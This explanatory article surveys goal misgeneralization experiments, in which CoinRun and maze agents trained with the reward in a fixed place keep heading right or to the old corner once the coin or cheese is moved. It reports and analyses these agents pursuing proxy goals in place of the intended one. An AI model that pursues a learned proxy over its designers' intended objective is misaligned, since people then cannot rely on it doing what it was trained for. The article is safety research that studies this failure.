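# Moved-goal (proxy-decorrelation) experiments in CoinRun and maze-navigation agents

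## What the experiments test and why training alone cannot answer it

Moved-goal experiments are tests in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers train an agent, here a program that plays a simple video game, on levels in which the rewarded object is always in the same place. Then they move the object and see where the agent goes. In the best-known cases, the object was a coin at the right-hand end of a level or a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze. After the move, many agents still headed right or to the old corner, while continuing to avoid hazards and solve mazes. Such an agent may have learned the wrong goal, or it may have only a habit of movement or a mixture of tendencies whose balance shifts with the situation. Its behavior in training does not show which.

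### The agent and its two games

At each step the agent receives a picture of the game and returns an action. The trained function that turns pictures into actions is the *policy*. The *reward* is a number that the training process assigns, which in CoinRun is 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. The agents in these experiments don't receive the reward as input. The training process uses it to adjust the weights of a neural network, and once training stops, the reward no longer changes what the agent does.

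The founding experiments all use a training method called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. The network has two outputs. The *actor* gives a probability for each possible action, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, and for every step the algorithm computes an advantage, written Â, which measures how much better things turned out than the critic had estimated. It then adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, each step of play contributes

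$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

to the quantity that training maximizes. The clipping removes the incentive to push a probability up or down by more than the fraction ε in one round (0.2 in the CoinRun and maze experiments). It discourages large updates without strictly preventing them, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions.

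These terms come only from states the agent has visited, so a situation that never arises in training adds nothing to the sum. The network's behavior in such a situation is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. The critic shapes the actor during training but does not pick the actions, so the two can diverge, as *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) points out.

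The games come from Procgen, a set of 16 that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI to test whether agents learn skills or merely memorize levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A program can generate a nearly unlimited number of levels. CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the far left and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. In Maze, the player is a mouse that must find the one piece of cheese in a maze of 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares.

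A human player already knows that coins and cheese are things to collect. The agent receives only a 64-by-64-pixel colour image (12,288 numbers), from which it picks one of 15 actions, and it has no memory of earlier images. In Maze the image shows the whole maze, but in CoinRun it shows a window that scrolls with the player. The coin is therefore out of view for most of a CoinRun level, so even an agent that pursues coins would need some other behaviour to get through the first part.

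Memorization of the training levels is a poor explanation for how the agents behaved in these tests. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained theirs on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Layouts, hazards and backgrounds varied across these levels, but the position of the rewarded object did not. Cobbe and colleagues had built CoinRun with the coin in a consistent position, so the experimenters left the training levels unchanged and varied the coin's position at test time. The standard Maze game puts the cheese anywhere, so they trained agents on a special version with the cheese always in the top right corner and tested them on the standard one.

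A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with reward in training but that an experimenter can separate from it. In CoinRun, the right-hand end of the level is a proxy for the coin. *Proxy decorrelation* means changing the test environment so that the proxy and the rewarded object no longer coincide.

### From a proposed maze to "goal misgeneralization"

Langosco and colleagues credit the idea for the maze to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who in 2019 called for a clean demonstration that an agent's capabilities can carry over to a new environment while its objective does not. He proposed training an agent on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then testing it on a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The intended task was to reach the exit, and the arrow was the proxy. The later cheese maze reverses these roles, making the object the intended goal and the location the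 proxy. In both cases, only the designer's intention distinguishes the goal from the proxy, because nothing in the training mazes does.

Matthew Barnett followed within days by proposing a maze of keys and chests where the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. Keys are scarce in training and plentiful in the test, so an agent that had learned to gather keys for their own sake would keep gathering them long after it had enough to open the chests.

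A team at the 2021 AI Safety Camp built both environments, and one member, Lee Sharkey, came up with the CoinRun version. When jbkjr and Langosco posted the results that June, they called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure". The 2022 conference paper renamed it *goal misgeneralization*, a term proposed by Rohin Shah, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment while appearing to pursue something other than the trained objective. The change was partly to prevent confusion with reward misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing. In these experiments, the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted. The name has lasted, though *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the 2022 definition only semi-formal because it doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

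That definition concerns the objective an agent appears to pursue, judged from what it does. This is the agent's *behavioural objective*, and jbkjr and Langosco equate it with a goal under the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a similar notion that does not require the network to contain any representation of a goal, and they accept that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also say explicitly that they have not shown a network that searches internally for ways to reach an objective. The experiments therefore began as demonstrations about behaviour, and the claim that the agent "has" a goal in some stronger sense needs further argument.

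### Four readings of the same run

Suppose an agent runs past a moved coin and ends up at the right-hand wall. At least four accounts of what it learned are worth distinguishing, and each implies a prediction about how the agent will generally behave when the coin is moved.

The *object goal* reading is that the agent pursues the coin itself. It should go to the coin wherever the coin is, doubling back if necessary. If it runs past a coin it can see and reach, that is direct evidence against this reading.

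The *place goal* reading is that the agent pursues a location, such as the end of the level or the top right corner of the maze. If so, it should head there from any starting point, touch the coin only when the coin is on the way, and return if something carries it past that location.

An agent with a *movement rule*, such as "go right when the way is clear", has no target. When the coin is moved, the agent behaves just like one with a place goal until it reaches the old end of the level, but it keeps going if the way continues past that point.

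The fourth reading is that the agent has *context-dependent drives*, meaning several partial tendencies that compete, with the situation determining which one prevails. Shard theory, a body of ideas about how training by reward forms values, calls these tendencies shards. If this reading is right, the agent should take a moved coin in some positions and pass it by in others, depending on factors such as how near it is.

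Descriptions of the CoinRun agent mix these accounts. In a single post, jbkjr and Langosco describe the agent as having learned to "get to the end of the level" and as having substituted the simple rule "move right" for the reward. Jacob Hilton, one of Procgen's makers, commented under the post that there was "no doubt" the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reports the same thing as fact. Moving the coin to the middle of a level gives evidence against the coin being the agent's goal, but it doesn't show whether the agent is trying to reach a place, the end of the level, or move in a direction, right.

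### A corridor of five squares

A toy case shows why training leaves this open. An agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, with the coin always on square 5. It can step left, step right or stay put, and the episode ends with a reward when it reaches the coin. Training can therefore produce only four situations, with the agent on square 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the coin on square 5. The policies "go to the coin", "go right" and "go to square 5" all choose a step to the right in all four. Three agents with these policies would take the same steps and collect the same rewards, so they would contribute the same terms to the sum that PPO maximizes, however many episodes they played.

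If the agent is on square 3 and the coin is on square 2, "go to the coin" picks left and "go right" picks right, so a single step tells them apart. If the coin is on square 4, both policies pick right and collect the coin. Seeing the agent collect the coin after it is moved from square 5 to square 4 is therefore no evidence that the agent pursues coins rather than going right, though an experimenter might well take it as such.

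| Reading | Agent on 3, coin on 5 (training) | Agent on 3, coin on 4 | Agent on 3, coin on 2 | Agent on 5, no coin, squares 6 and 7 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object goal | right | right | left | no prediction |
| Place goal (square 5) | right | right | right | stays |
| Movement rule | right | right | right | right |
| Context-dependent drives | right | right | left if the coin's pull is the stronger | depends on which drives remain active |

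The last column is there because separating a place goal from a movement rule in this corridor requires altering the place, not just moving the coin. Langosco and colleagues did the equivalent in CoinRun by building an end wall that the agent can pass through.

The agent and coin can occupy different squares in 20 ways. In ten of these, the coin is to the agent's right, so "go right" agrees with "go to the coin"; four of these ten are the training situations. In the other ten, the coin is to the left and the policies disagree. But an agent that starts every run on square 1 never gets into any of those ten, because it picks up the coin on its way. A thousand tests with the coin placed at random on squares 2 to 5 could therefore give a perfect score to an agent that cannot see coins.

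The object therefore has to be moved off the agent's habitual route, such as behind the agent, onto a ledge it would otherwise run beneath, or down a side passage. CoinRun levels have height as well as length, so a randomly placed coin is often off the route, but not always. Because the agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it couldn't see it. A collection rate means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

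The correlation in CoinRun was built into the levels, but an agent's own habits can also create a misleading one. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained PPO agents in a T-shaped maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward of +1 and which gives −1. The agents could remember the signal, but once an agent had settled on one path for green and another for purple, it no longer needed to, because its location carried the same information. When Suau and colleagues put ice across the middle of the maze, the agents slid from one path to the other and their scores fell, because they could no longer choose the right goal when off their usual path. *Breaking Habits* (2025), which takes up the same problem, distinguishes this failure from failures in a changed environment, since the unfamiliar routes lie within the environment the agent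 trained in. In CoinRun, both the level design and the agent's habits contribute. With the coin at the far end, a trained agent practically never stands to the right of a coin it has not collected, so training neither rewards nor corrects anything it might do there.

### What decides between policies that score the same

Shah and colleagues describe the general case using two settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, which both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. If reward does not select between them, which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to find first, and on chance, such as its random starting weights.

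Langosco and colleagues conjecture that agents tend to learn proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended objective, or that offer more frequent success along the way. The 2021 post proposed more specifically that in both CoinRun and the cheese maze, the winning policy is simple in terms of actions, "simply move as far right as possible". A commenter, adamShimi, objected that reaching the top right corner of a maze seems much more complicated than always moving right. The objection has some force, because a mouse that only moved up and right would get stuck in the first dead end. The maze agent must therefore have learned some way around walls, and a movement rule for Maze must be more complex than one for CoinRun.

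Even if some training levels distinguish the true goal from the proxy, training can still produce an agent that pursues the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which this can happen. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. With "reach square 5" as the proxy, a corridor level that starts the agent on 3 with the coin on 4 is non-distinguishing, and one with the coin on 2 is distinguishing. Suppose a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most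 1 on each of the others, so its average shortfall is at most α, or 0.001 if one level in a thousand is distinguishing. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it may return this agent. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, so experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

A gridworld experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that an agent's behaviour can fall between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy. Their agent earns reward for apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields, which are useful only against monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters are almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroys them all early on, after which shields are useless. The agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though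 less exclusively than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit the training episodes, with the learned behaviour somewhere in the middle. Reward had favoured apples over shields throughout, so the information that separates these goals was available to the agent, but it did well enough in training without using it.

### The same gap for an outside observer

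Besides the gap between reward and policy, there is a second gap between an agent's behaviour and what an observer infers from it. Economists and computer scientists studied this gap well before the CoinRun experiments. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the reasons this can fail into two kinds. Some ambiguities, which they call representational, remain under any test: a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, and multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no choices. The more interesting problem is *experimental unidentifiability*, where two reward functions both fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other setting.

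Amin and Singh's illustration could be a moved-goal experiment. An agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is mildly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in the original grid. Amin and Singh rearrange the walls, and the agent's new route reveals that y does attract it. A further arrangement shows that it prefers y once x is at least 11 steps away and y no more than 4. They prove that an experimenter with complete freedom to redesign the environment can recover the reward function, up to the harmless ambiguities, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids with rewards of up to 10, the best method confined to a single maze still produced a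 reward estimate that was off by more than 5 points at its worst square. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) later showed something similar in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for agents that act with some randomness, whose behaviour in sufficiently different environments fixes the reward up to a constant.

Langosco and colleagues draw this parallel themselves, arguing that goal misgeneralization can arise when the situations that distinguish an agent's behavioural objective from the intended one occur only at test time. Moving the coin is the kind of experiment Amin and Singh recommend.

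The parallel is limited because Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally for one reward function that stays the same from maze to maze, which is part of what is in doubt for a trained network. A choice that varies with the situation doesn't by itself refute the assumption. Their agent goes to x or to y depending on the distances, and a single fixed reward explains both choices. An agent that fetched a coin one step behind it but ignored a coin ten steps behind it might likewise be weighing two rewards against each other. An agent would be harder to explain this way if its choice changed with something that doesn't affect how hard the object is to reach, such as the straight-line distance to an object on the far side of a wall when the walking distance stays the same.

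## CoinRun with the coin moved

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) contains the first published CoinRun results with the coin moved. The post by jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco reports the same experiments. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues added several experiments that give more direct evidence of what the agent had learned.

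The test levels had layouts that were new to the agent, and unlike in training, the coin was placed at a random spot that the player could reach. Since the agent copes well with new layouts, the coin's position is the difference that matters.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, says that a level ends when the player dies in a collision, touches the coin, or reaches 1,000 steps. During training, the coin was at the end of the level, so an agent that got there alive also got the coin, and the level ended. In the test, an agent that misses the moved coin can reach the end wall with many steps left, which never happened in training.

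In the test, the agent mostly ran or jumped past the coin and continued to the end of the level, though it collected some coins by running into them. It still jumped obstacles, avoided enemies and crossed platforms. To distinguish a loss of skill from a wrong objective, Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. They recorded a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and a failure of objective if it missed the coin and reached the end. Failures of objective can be common only if the agent can still play the game.

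The result has held across more than one training run and learning algorithm. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and an agent with memory, using ten random seeds. With the coin in the middle of the level, their agent typically ignored it and went to the end. jbkjr and Langosco also took a CoinRun agent that Jacob Hilton's team had published in 2020 and ran it on their own moved-coin levels, where it behaved like theirs. All these agents had trained only with the coin in its usual place. Moving even a few coins during training changes the outcome considerably.

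### Hitting a coin without seeing it

The agent collected some of the coins by accident, possibly many of them. An agent that runs and jumps from one end of a level to the other passes through much of the space where a coin might be.

Scores on ordinary CoinRun show roughly how well a player can do without seeing the game. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) reports that a program pressing buttons at random on the easy setting scored 3.28 out of 10 on levels held back from training, or about one coin in three. Procgen's creators had earlier trained a policy with the picture blanked out and reported a CoinRun score of 5, or half the coins. These figures do not carry over directly to the moved-coin tests, because Langosco and colleagues used the hard setting and a moved coin is usually nearer the start, which spares a blind player some hazards but may also put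 the coin off the player's path. Still, a collection rate of 50 per cent is not good evidence that an agent is partly seeking the coin, since a policy that sees nothing can reach that rate on ordinary levels.

Langosco and colleagues used an invisible-coin baseline to estimate how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that, but far more often than an agent pursuing coins would.

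Neither an object goal nor a pure movement rule explains that gap well, since drawing the coin on the screen should make no difference to an agent that only follows a direction. One version of the context-dependent reading would fit better: the agent is attracted to coins, but usually too weakly to interrupt its run to the right. The gap could also arise without any attraction, because the agent never saw a yellow disc in the middle of a level during training, and seeing one may change when it jumps.

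### A blind runner and an excess of 3.63 points

In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent using the same recipe as Langosco and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. Their baseline, which collected it in 55.50 per cent, was a fixed routine with no network. It switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. They note in a footnote that their score is quite different from the one in the 2022 paper, and that one of its authors confirmed that the two groups had used different baselines.

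Chance in the choice of levels cannot explain the 3.63-point difference. With 50,000 levels, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so if the baseline played as many levels as the agent, the difference is more than eleven times its standard error. The difference is harder to interpret because the baseline is blind to both hazards and coins.

Let *q* be the probability that a player gets as far as the coin alive, and *h* the probability that it touches the coin once it has got that far. Then

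$$\text{collection rate} = q \times h$$

Suppose first that the trained agent and the baseline are equally likely to touch a coin they pass, so that *h* is the same for both. The ratio of their collection rates, 0.5913 / 0.5550 = 1.065, is then also the ratio of their values of *q*. The trained agent could therefore produce the whole excess by getting as far as the coin only 6.5 per cent more often than the baseline, which runs into saws and monsters without seeing them. An advantage that small would be unsurprising after 200 million steps of training.

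The trained agent could collect more coins than the blind baseline and still be worse at hitting the coins it reaches. Suppose, using invented but not unrealistic numbers, that the baseline gets as far as the coin in 80 per cent of levels and the trained agent in 95 per cent. The baseline would then touch 69 per cent of the coins it reached, and the trained agent only 62 per cent. Something like this could happen if the baseline's constant random jumping hits coins that an agent that jumps less would run underneath.

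Armstrong and colleagues give no survival rates, so *q* and *h* are unknown. The 3.63-point excess is therefore compatible with a weak attraction to coins, no attraction, or a tendency to miss them. The team thought it plausible that the excess came only from avoiding monsters and lava and from not getting stuck.

A better control is the same agent with the coin hidden, because hiding the coin doesn't change the agent's ability to survive or its jumping habits. Shah and colleagues ran that comparison, averaging rewards over 1,000 episodes. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, and they concluded that it had been hitting coins at random on its way to the end of the level. This is not fully consistent with Langosco and colleagues' finding that their agent did somewhat better than a coin-blind one. The two groups used different algorithms, and only one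 of the agents had a memory, so a slight response to coins may have formed in only one of them. Both results count against a strong attraction to coins.

Missed coins need to be interpreted as carefully as collected ones. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent failed to collect about 41 per cent of the coins, but it did not run past all of those it missed. In one level, the coin sits on an edge with monsters just beyond it, and the agent stays at the left and never gets near the coin. A movement rule such as "go right when the way is clear" would produce this behaviour. Because the agent reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, the result is little evidence of whether it prefers the end to the coin. The collection rate alone does not distinguish such stalls from deaths on the way or from cases in which the agent ran past a coin within reach, and only those last cases are evidence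 about its goals.

### The ACE agents

Armstrong and colleagues mainly present a remedy, a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). An ACE agent first trains on ordinary levels. It then explores 50 levels with the coin moved, without reward and heading mostly to the right, and stores the images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

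A "prudent" agent can then maximize the average of both candidate rewards. Alternatively, a person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the correct reward, which supplies a single bit of information. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen reward in place of the real one.

| Player | What it had to go on | Coins collected |
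|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing; a random mix of three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | Rewards on ordinary levels | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | The same, plus unrewarded images from moved-coin levels | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with human choice | The same, plus one choice between two images | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the better ACE agent's improvement over the baseline as more than four times that of the standard agent (16.20 points against 3.63). This ratio is a poor summary because its denominator is the small excess discussed above. If the baseline died a little less often, that excess would shrink and the ratio would grow. The difference of 12.57 points between the two agents is more informative. The better ACE agent still missed 28 per cent of the coins, so the subtitle's claim of "solving" goal misgeneralization overstates the result.

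ACE is mainly useful as a control for studying what the standard agent learned. Both candidate rewards fit everything the agent experienced in training, which is the same ambiguity as in the five-square corridor, but in a real game. The better ACE agent's success also shows that a network can pick out the coin in the images and reach it in levels where the standard agent does not.

### The coin behind the agent

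One pair of recordings illustrates the second point especially well. In a short level, both the standard agent and the ACE agent jump over the coin and land to the right of it. The ACE agent then goes back for it, while the standard agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall without stopping, with the coin in plain view below and behind it.

This is the corridor case with the agent on square 3 and the coin on square 2. The ACE agent made the return trip, so the way back was not blocked. The player also has enough time, with 1,000 steps and no other task.

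The agent's failure to turn back for a coin it has passed is limited evidence about its goal. Hilton's team noted that in ordinary play coins never appear in the left half of the picture, because the player is always in the centre and the coin is always ahead. A network could therefore have learned to approach coins on its right and to do nothing in particular about coins on its left. The failure to turn back is evidence against a goal of reaching the coin wherever it is, but not against this narrower tendency. The agent's habit of jumping over a coin in front of it, which appears in several of the published recordings, is better evidence against the narrower tendency.

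The endless jumping may also be partly due to how the testers chose actions from the network's output. A tester can draw an action at random according to the actor's probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari compared the two rules on ordinary CoinRun with identical weights. Drawing at random scored 5.72 out of 10, while always taking the most probable action scored 3.57, which Keshari could not distinguish from random button-pressing. His agents had trained for only 8 million steps, and the rules should differ less for an agent whose probabilities are more concentrated on one action. But an agent without memory that always takes its most probable action will do the same thing every time it sees the same picture, so it can get stuck in a loop that a little randomness would break. Armstrong and colleagues do not state which rule they used.

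### Through the wall

All the evidence so far is against the coin being the agent's goal. It doesn't show whether the agent is trying to reach a particular place or following a rule about how to move, because an ordinary wall at the end of the level stops both kinds of agent.

Langosco and colleagues used a passable end wall to test whether the actor followed a movement rule or a place goal. It went through the wall in all 114 runs, as expected if it followed a movement rule rather than a place goal. If the runs are independent, the agent's chance of stopping at the wall is below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

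This is the clearest single result supporting the movement rule in CoinRun. It also corrects the common description of the agent as trying to reach the end of the level, which was reasonable while the agent could go no further. A place goal of "as far right as possible", which moves further off once the wall gives way, differs only in wording from the rule "go right", because both call for the same step in every situation.

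A more serious reservation is that the agent never had to stop anywhere in training, because reaching the coin ended the level. Its network might therefore contain something like a destination even though the agent never learned to stop there. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, but nothing the agent did in these runs requires us to assume it.

The researchers' names for the proxy changed along with the evidence. In 2021, Koch and colleagues called it an "action space" proxy because "move right" is a simple rule for acting, and they put the cheese maze under the same heading. By 2022, the researchers were calling the CoinRun proxy *directional* and the maze proxy a *location*. Unlike the older label, the newer ones distinguish between following a direction, as the CoinRun agent does, and heading for a corner, as the maze agent does.

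### The critic's different proxy

In the same levels with a passable wall, the critic gave its highest value estimates to the spot just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through that spot and the wall.

The training method gives a reason to expect the two outputs to rely on different features. The critic has to predict future reward, with each step of delay reducing it by a factor of 0.999. If the agent is going to reach the coin after *k* more steps, the right estimate on the game's own scale is

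$$V = 10 \times 0.999^{k}$$

which comes to about 7.4 at 300 steps from the coin, 9.0 at 100 steps and 9.9 at 10 steps. To get this right, the critic needs to know how much of the level is left, and a wall coming into view is excellent evidence that little is left. The actor has no use for that information. Apart from detours around obstacles, its best action is to go right at every distance. So the same training can teach the critic to look for the wall and the actor to ignore it. Langosco and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it needs nothing beyond the training method and the layout of the levels.

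Taking the critic's estimates as a record of what the agent "values" would lead one to expect it to stop at the wall, which it didn't do in any of the 114 runs. If training had continued in levels with passable walls, an unrewarded step from the highly rated spot to a lower-rated one would have had a negative advantage, so the critic's estimates would at first have made the actor more likely to stop at the wall.

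The critic responds to the coin in much the same way as the actor. In their early work, jbkjr and Langosco tracked the critic's estimate through one test run. It rose much more sharply just before the agent could reach the right-hand wall than at the coin, though they thought it plausible that the critic also responded to the coin. One run is weak evidence, but the 2022 paper tested the critic on 950 images and found that it was indifferent to the coin.

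Langosco and colleagues also produced attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's estimate would respond to a small change in each pixel. The end wall stood out on these maps, and the coin, enemies and saws occasionally did too. The wall therefore appears to matter more to the critic than the coin does, though the coin may still matter somewhat. Two features of the method make the maps less informative. The direction of an effect was often hard to interpret (a saw might appear to raise the estimate), so the researchers relied on its size alone. They also scaled each map to its own strongest pixel, which makes a modest response to the coin look smaller whenever a wall is in the picture. In addition, slightly changing a few pixels is different from removing the coin, so the maps and the 950 images do not measure quite the same thing.

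### A coin detector in an agent that ignores coins

The critic's insensitivity to the coin is surprising given what Hilton's team had found a year before the moved-coin experiments. They had trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun and built tools to show which objects in the picture affected its critic. The tools analyze the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between picture and output. In the layers that process the image, the activations form grids laid out like the picture, called *channels*. The tools look for combinations of channels that respond together, show the image patches that activate each combination most, and divide the critic's estimate among the combinations. One combination responded to coins and usually raised the estimate in ordinary levels, as one would expect from a network that had learned to associate coins with reward.

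jbkjr and Langosco later ran this same agent on moved-coin levels, where it went past the coin. A network can therefore contain a working coin detector, and a critic that assigns higher value to coins in familiar levels, without the agent going to the coin when it is placed elsewhere.

Hilton's team had described one way this can happen. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every ordinary level. Suppose the network's estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same predictions, so training doesn't favor either split. The credit the coin gets in ordinary levels is therefore partly arbitrary, and it is a poor guide to what happens when the coin and the wall are apart.

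jbkjr and Langosco applied the tools to the moved-coin levels to see whether the critic still valued the coin there. In general, the coin no longer received any positive value. The neat coin detector had also disappeared from the analysis. Coins now turned up in several combinations of channels, some of which also responded to saws or to coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive and suggested that the network's way of detecting coins depends on the surroundings.

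Hilton replied under the post with four cautions. The most basic was that his team's agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version. The original showed the player's speed as two grey squares in the top left corner of the image. *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the page for the Procgen software, confirms that the current version omits these squares and describes the game as significantly harder as a result. The test images therefore differed more from the agent's training images than jbkjr and Langosco had realized. The missing squares may have affected the coin detector in particular, because Hilton's team had found that it also responded to one of them when the player was running right at full speed.

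jbkjr and Langosco had used the moved-coin levels both to find the important combinations of channels and to measure their effect on the critic. If the coin's effect was weaker in those levels, the tools might have missed the coin detector even though it still had some effect. Hilton therefore suggested finding the combinations in ordinary levels and then measuring their effect in the moved-coin levels.

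Even a real drop in the coin's effect could have two causes. The early part of the network may respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later part may make less use of an equally strong response. Hilton expected a mixture of both. The cause matters for understanding what the agent learned, because the agent may barely detect the moved coin or may detect it without using that information.

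His last point was that the sample patches show only the cases that excite a combination most strongly, so coins can fill the display even if the combination gives them little weight. In his own team's results, one combination's samples all showed saws, although it often responded to platforms without saws. Samples that mix coins with saws or ground are therefore weak evidence that the coin detector had broken up.

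Hilton accepted the behavioural result, and none of this changes it. The cautions about his team's tools weaken any detailed account, based on the 2021 analysis alone, of how the coin loses its value inside the network. They do not apply to the 950 images in the 2022 paper.

### An agent that can ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, gave a standard CoinRun agent access to an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin moved. The expert chose the action whenever a measure of the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold. They ran each version on 1,000 levels. An agent that recognized a misplaced coin as new might be expected to call for help when it encountered one.

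When the measures were based on the agent's own action probabilities, it rarely called for help before missing the coin. It called most often afterward, at the far right wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the agent was never at the wall with the level still running during training, so training never sharpened its action probabilities there, and a movement rule is no use against a solid wall. An agent with no expectations about coins would also be expected to have broad action probabilities in that situation.

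They then trained two switching programs directly on the moved-coin levels to choose, at each step, whether the standard agent or the expert should act. One took the game image as input and used the expert on 11.4 per cent of steps with the coin present and on none without it. The other took only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer as input and used the expert on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins lay and a good jump mattered. Both programs did far better than any of the uncertainty measures.

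Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The contrast between the two programs supports them, since training should have led the program rewarded for reaching coins to use any coin information it could find. But that program could also earn reward by using the ledges, so it may have left a fainter trace of the coin unused. Their finding also covers only a late layer of the network, whereas the coin detector that Hilton's team found was in the third of five image-processing layers, well before the output. The agents were different, but the two observations are compatible. A network may detect the coin early on and lose that information before the layers that determine its actions, because in ordinary levels the coin would have added little there to what the wall and the habit of running right already supplied. Training a simple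 classifier to detect the coin's presence from each layer would test that more directly than either experiment did.

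## Mazes with the cheese moved

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of maze agents that differed only in where the cheese could appear during training. One agent always found its cheese in the top right corner, and it keeps running to that corner when the cheese is somewhere else. Retellings usually give only this result, but the agent that other researchers have studied most closely reaches moved cheese more often than not.

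The *fixed-corner agent* was trained with the cheese always on the top right square. The *5×5 agent* was trained with it on a random free square in the 5 by 5 block at the top right. Both agents have the same network design and went through the same PPO training procedure. It is easy to attribute one agent's behaviour to the other, which changes the conclusion about what the mouse learned.

### Cheese always in the corner

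When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese on random squares, the fixed-corner agent ignored it and went to the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that the same agent did not pursue cheese outside the top right block.

That is strong evidence that the agent isn't pursuing the cheese. It can see the whole maze, including the cheese, from the first step, so it can't be failing because it saw the cheese too late, which might sometimes explain failures in CoinRun.

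It is harder to tell whether the agent has a place goal or a movement rule, but two features of the task favour a place goal. The mazes vary in size, with wall filling the rest of the image, so the top right corner of the maze is not at a fixed position in the image. The mazes also have no loops, so only one route leads to the corner, and an agent that simply went up and right would seldom find it.

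But the evidence is weaker than it was for the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues ran the test with a passable wall only in CoinRun, and a similar test would be less informative here. Extending the maze past its old corner produces a larger maze with its own corner, and the agent has trained on mazes of many sizes. The mouse would still end up at the same square whether its goal was "go to the corner" or "get as far up and right as the maze allows." A place goal is the simpler description of an agent that picks the correct branch at fork after fork, but it isn't the only one that fits.

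### An agent that often reaches the cheese

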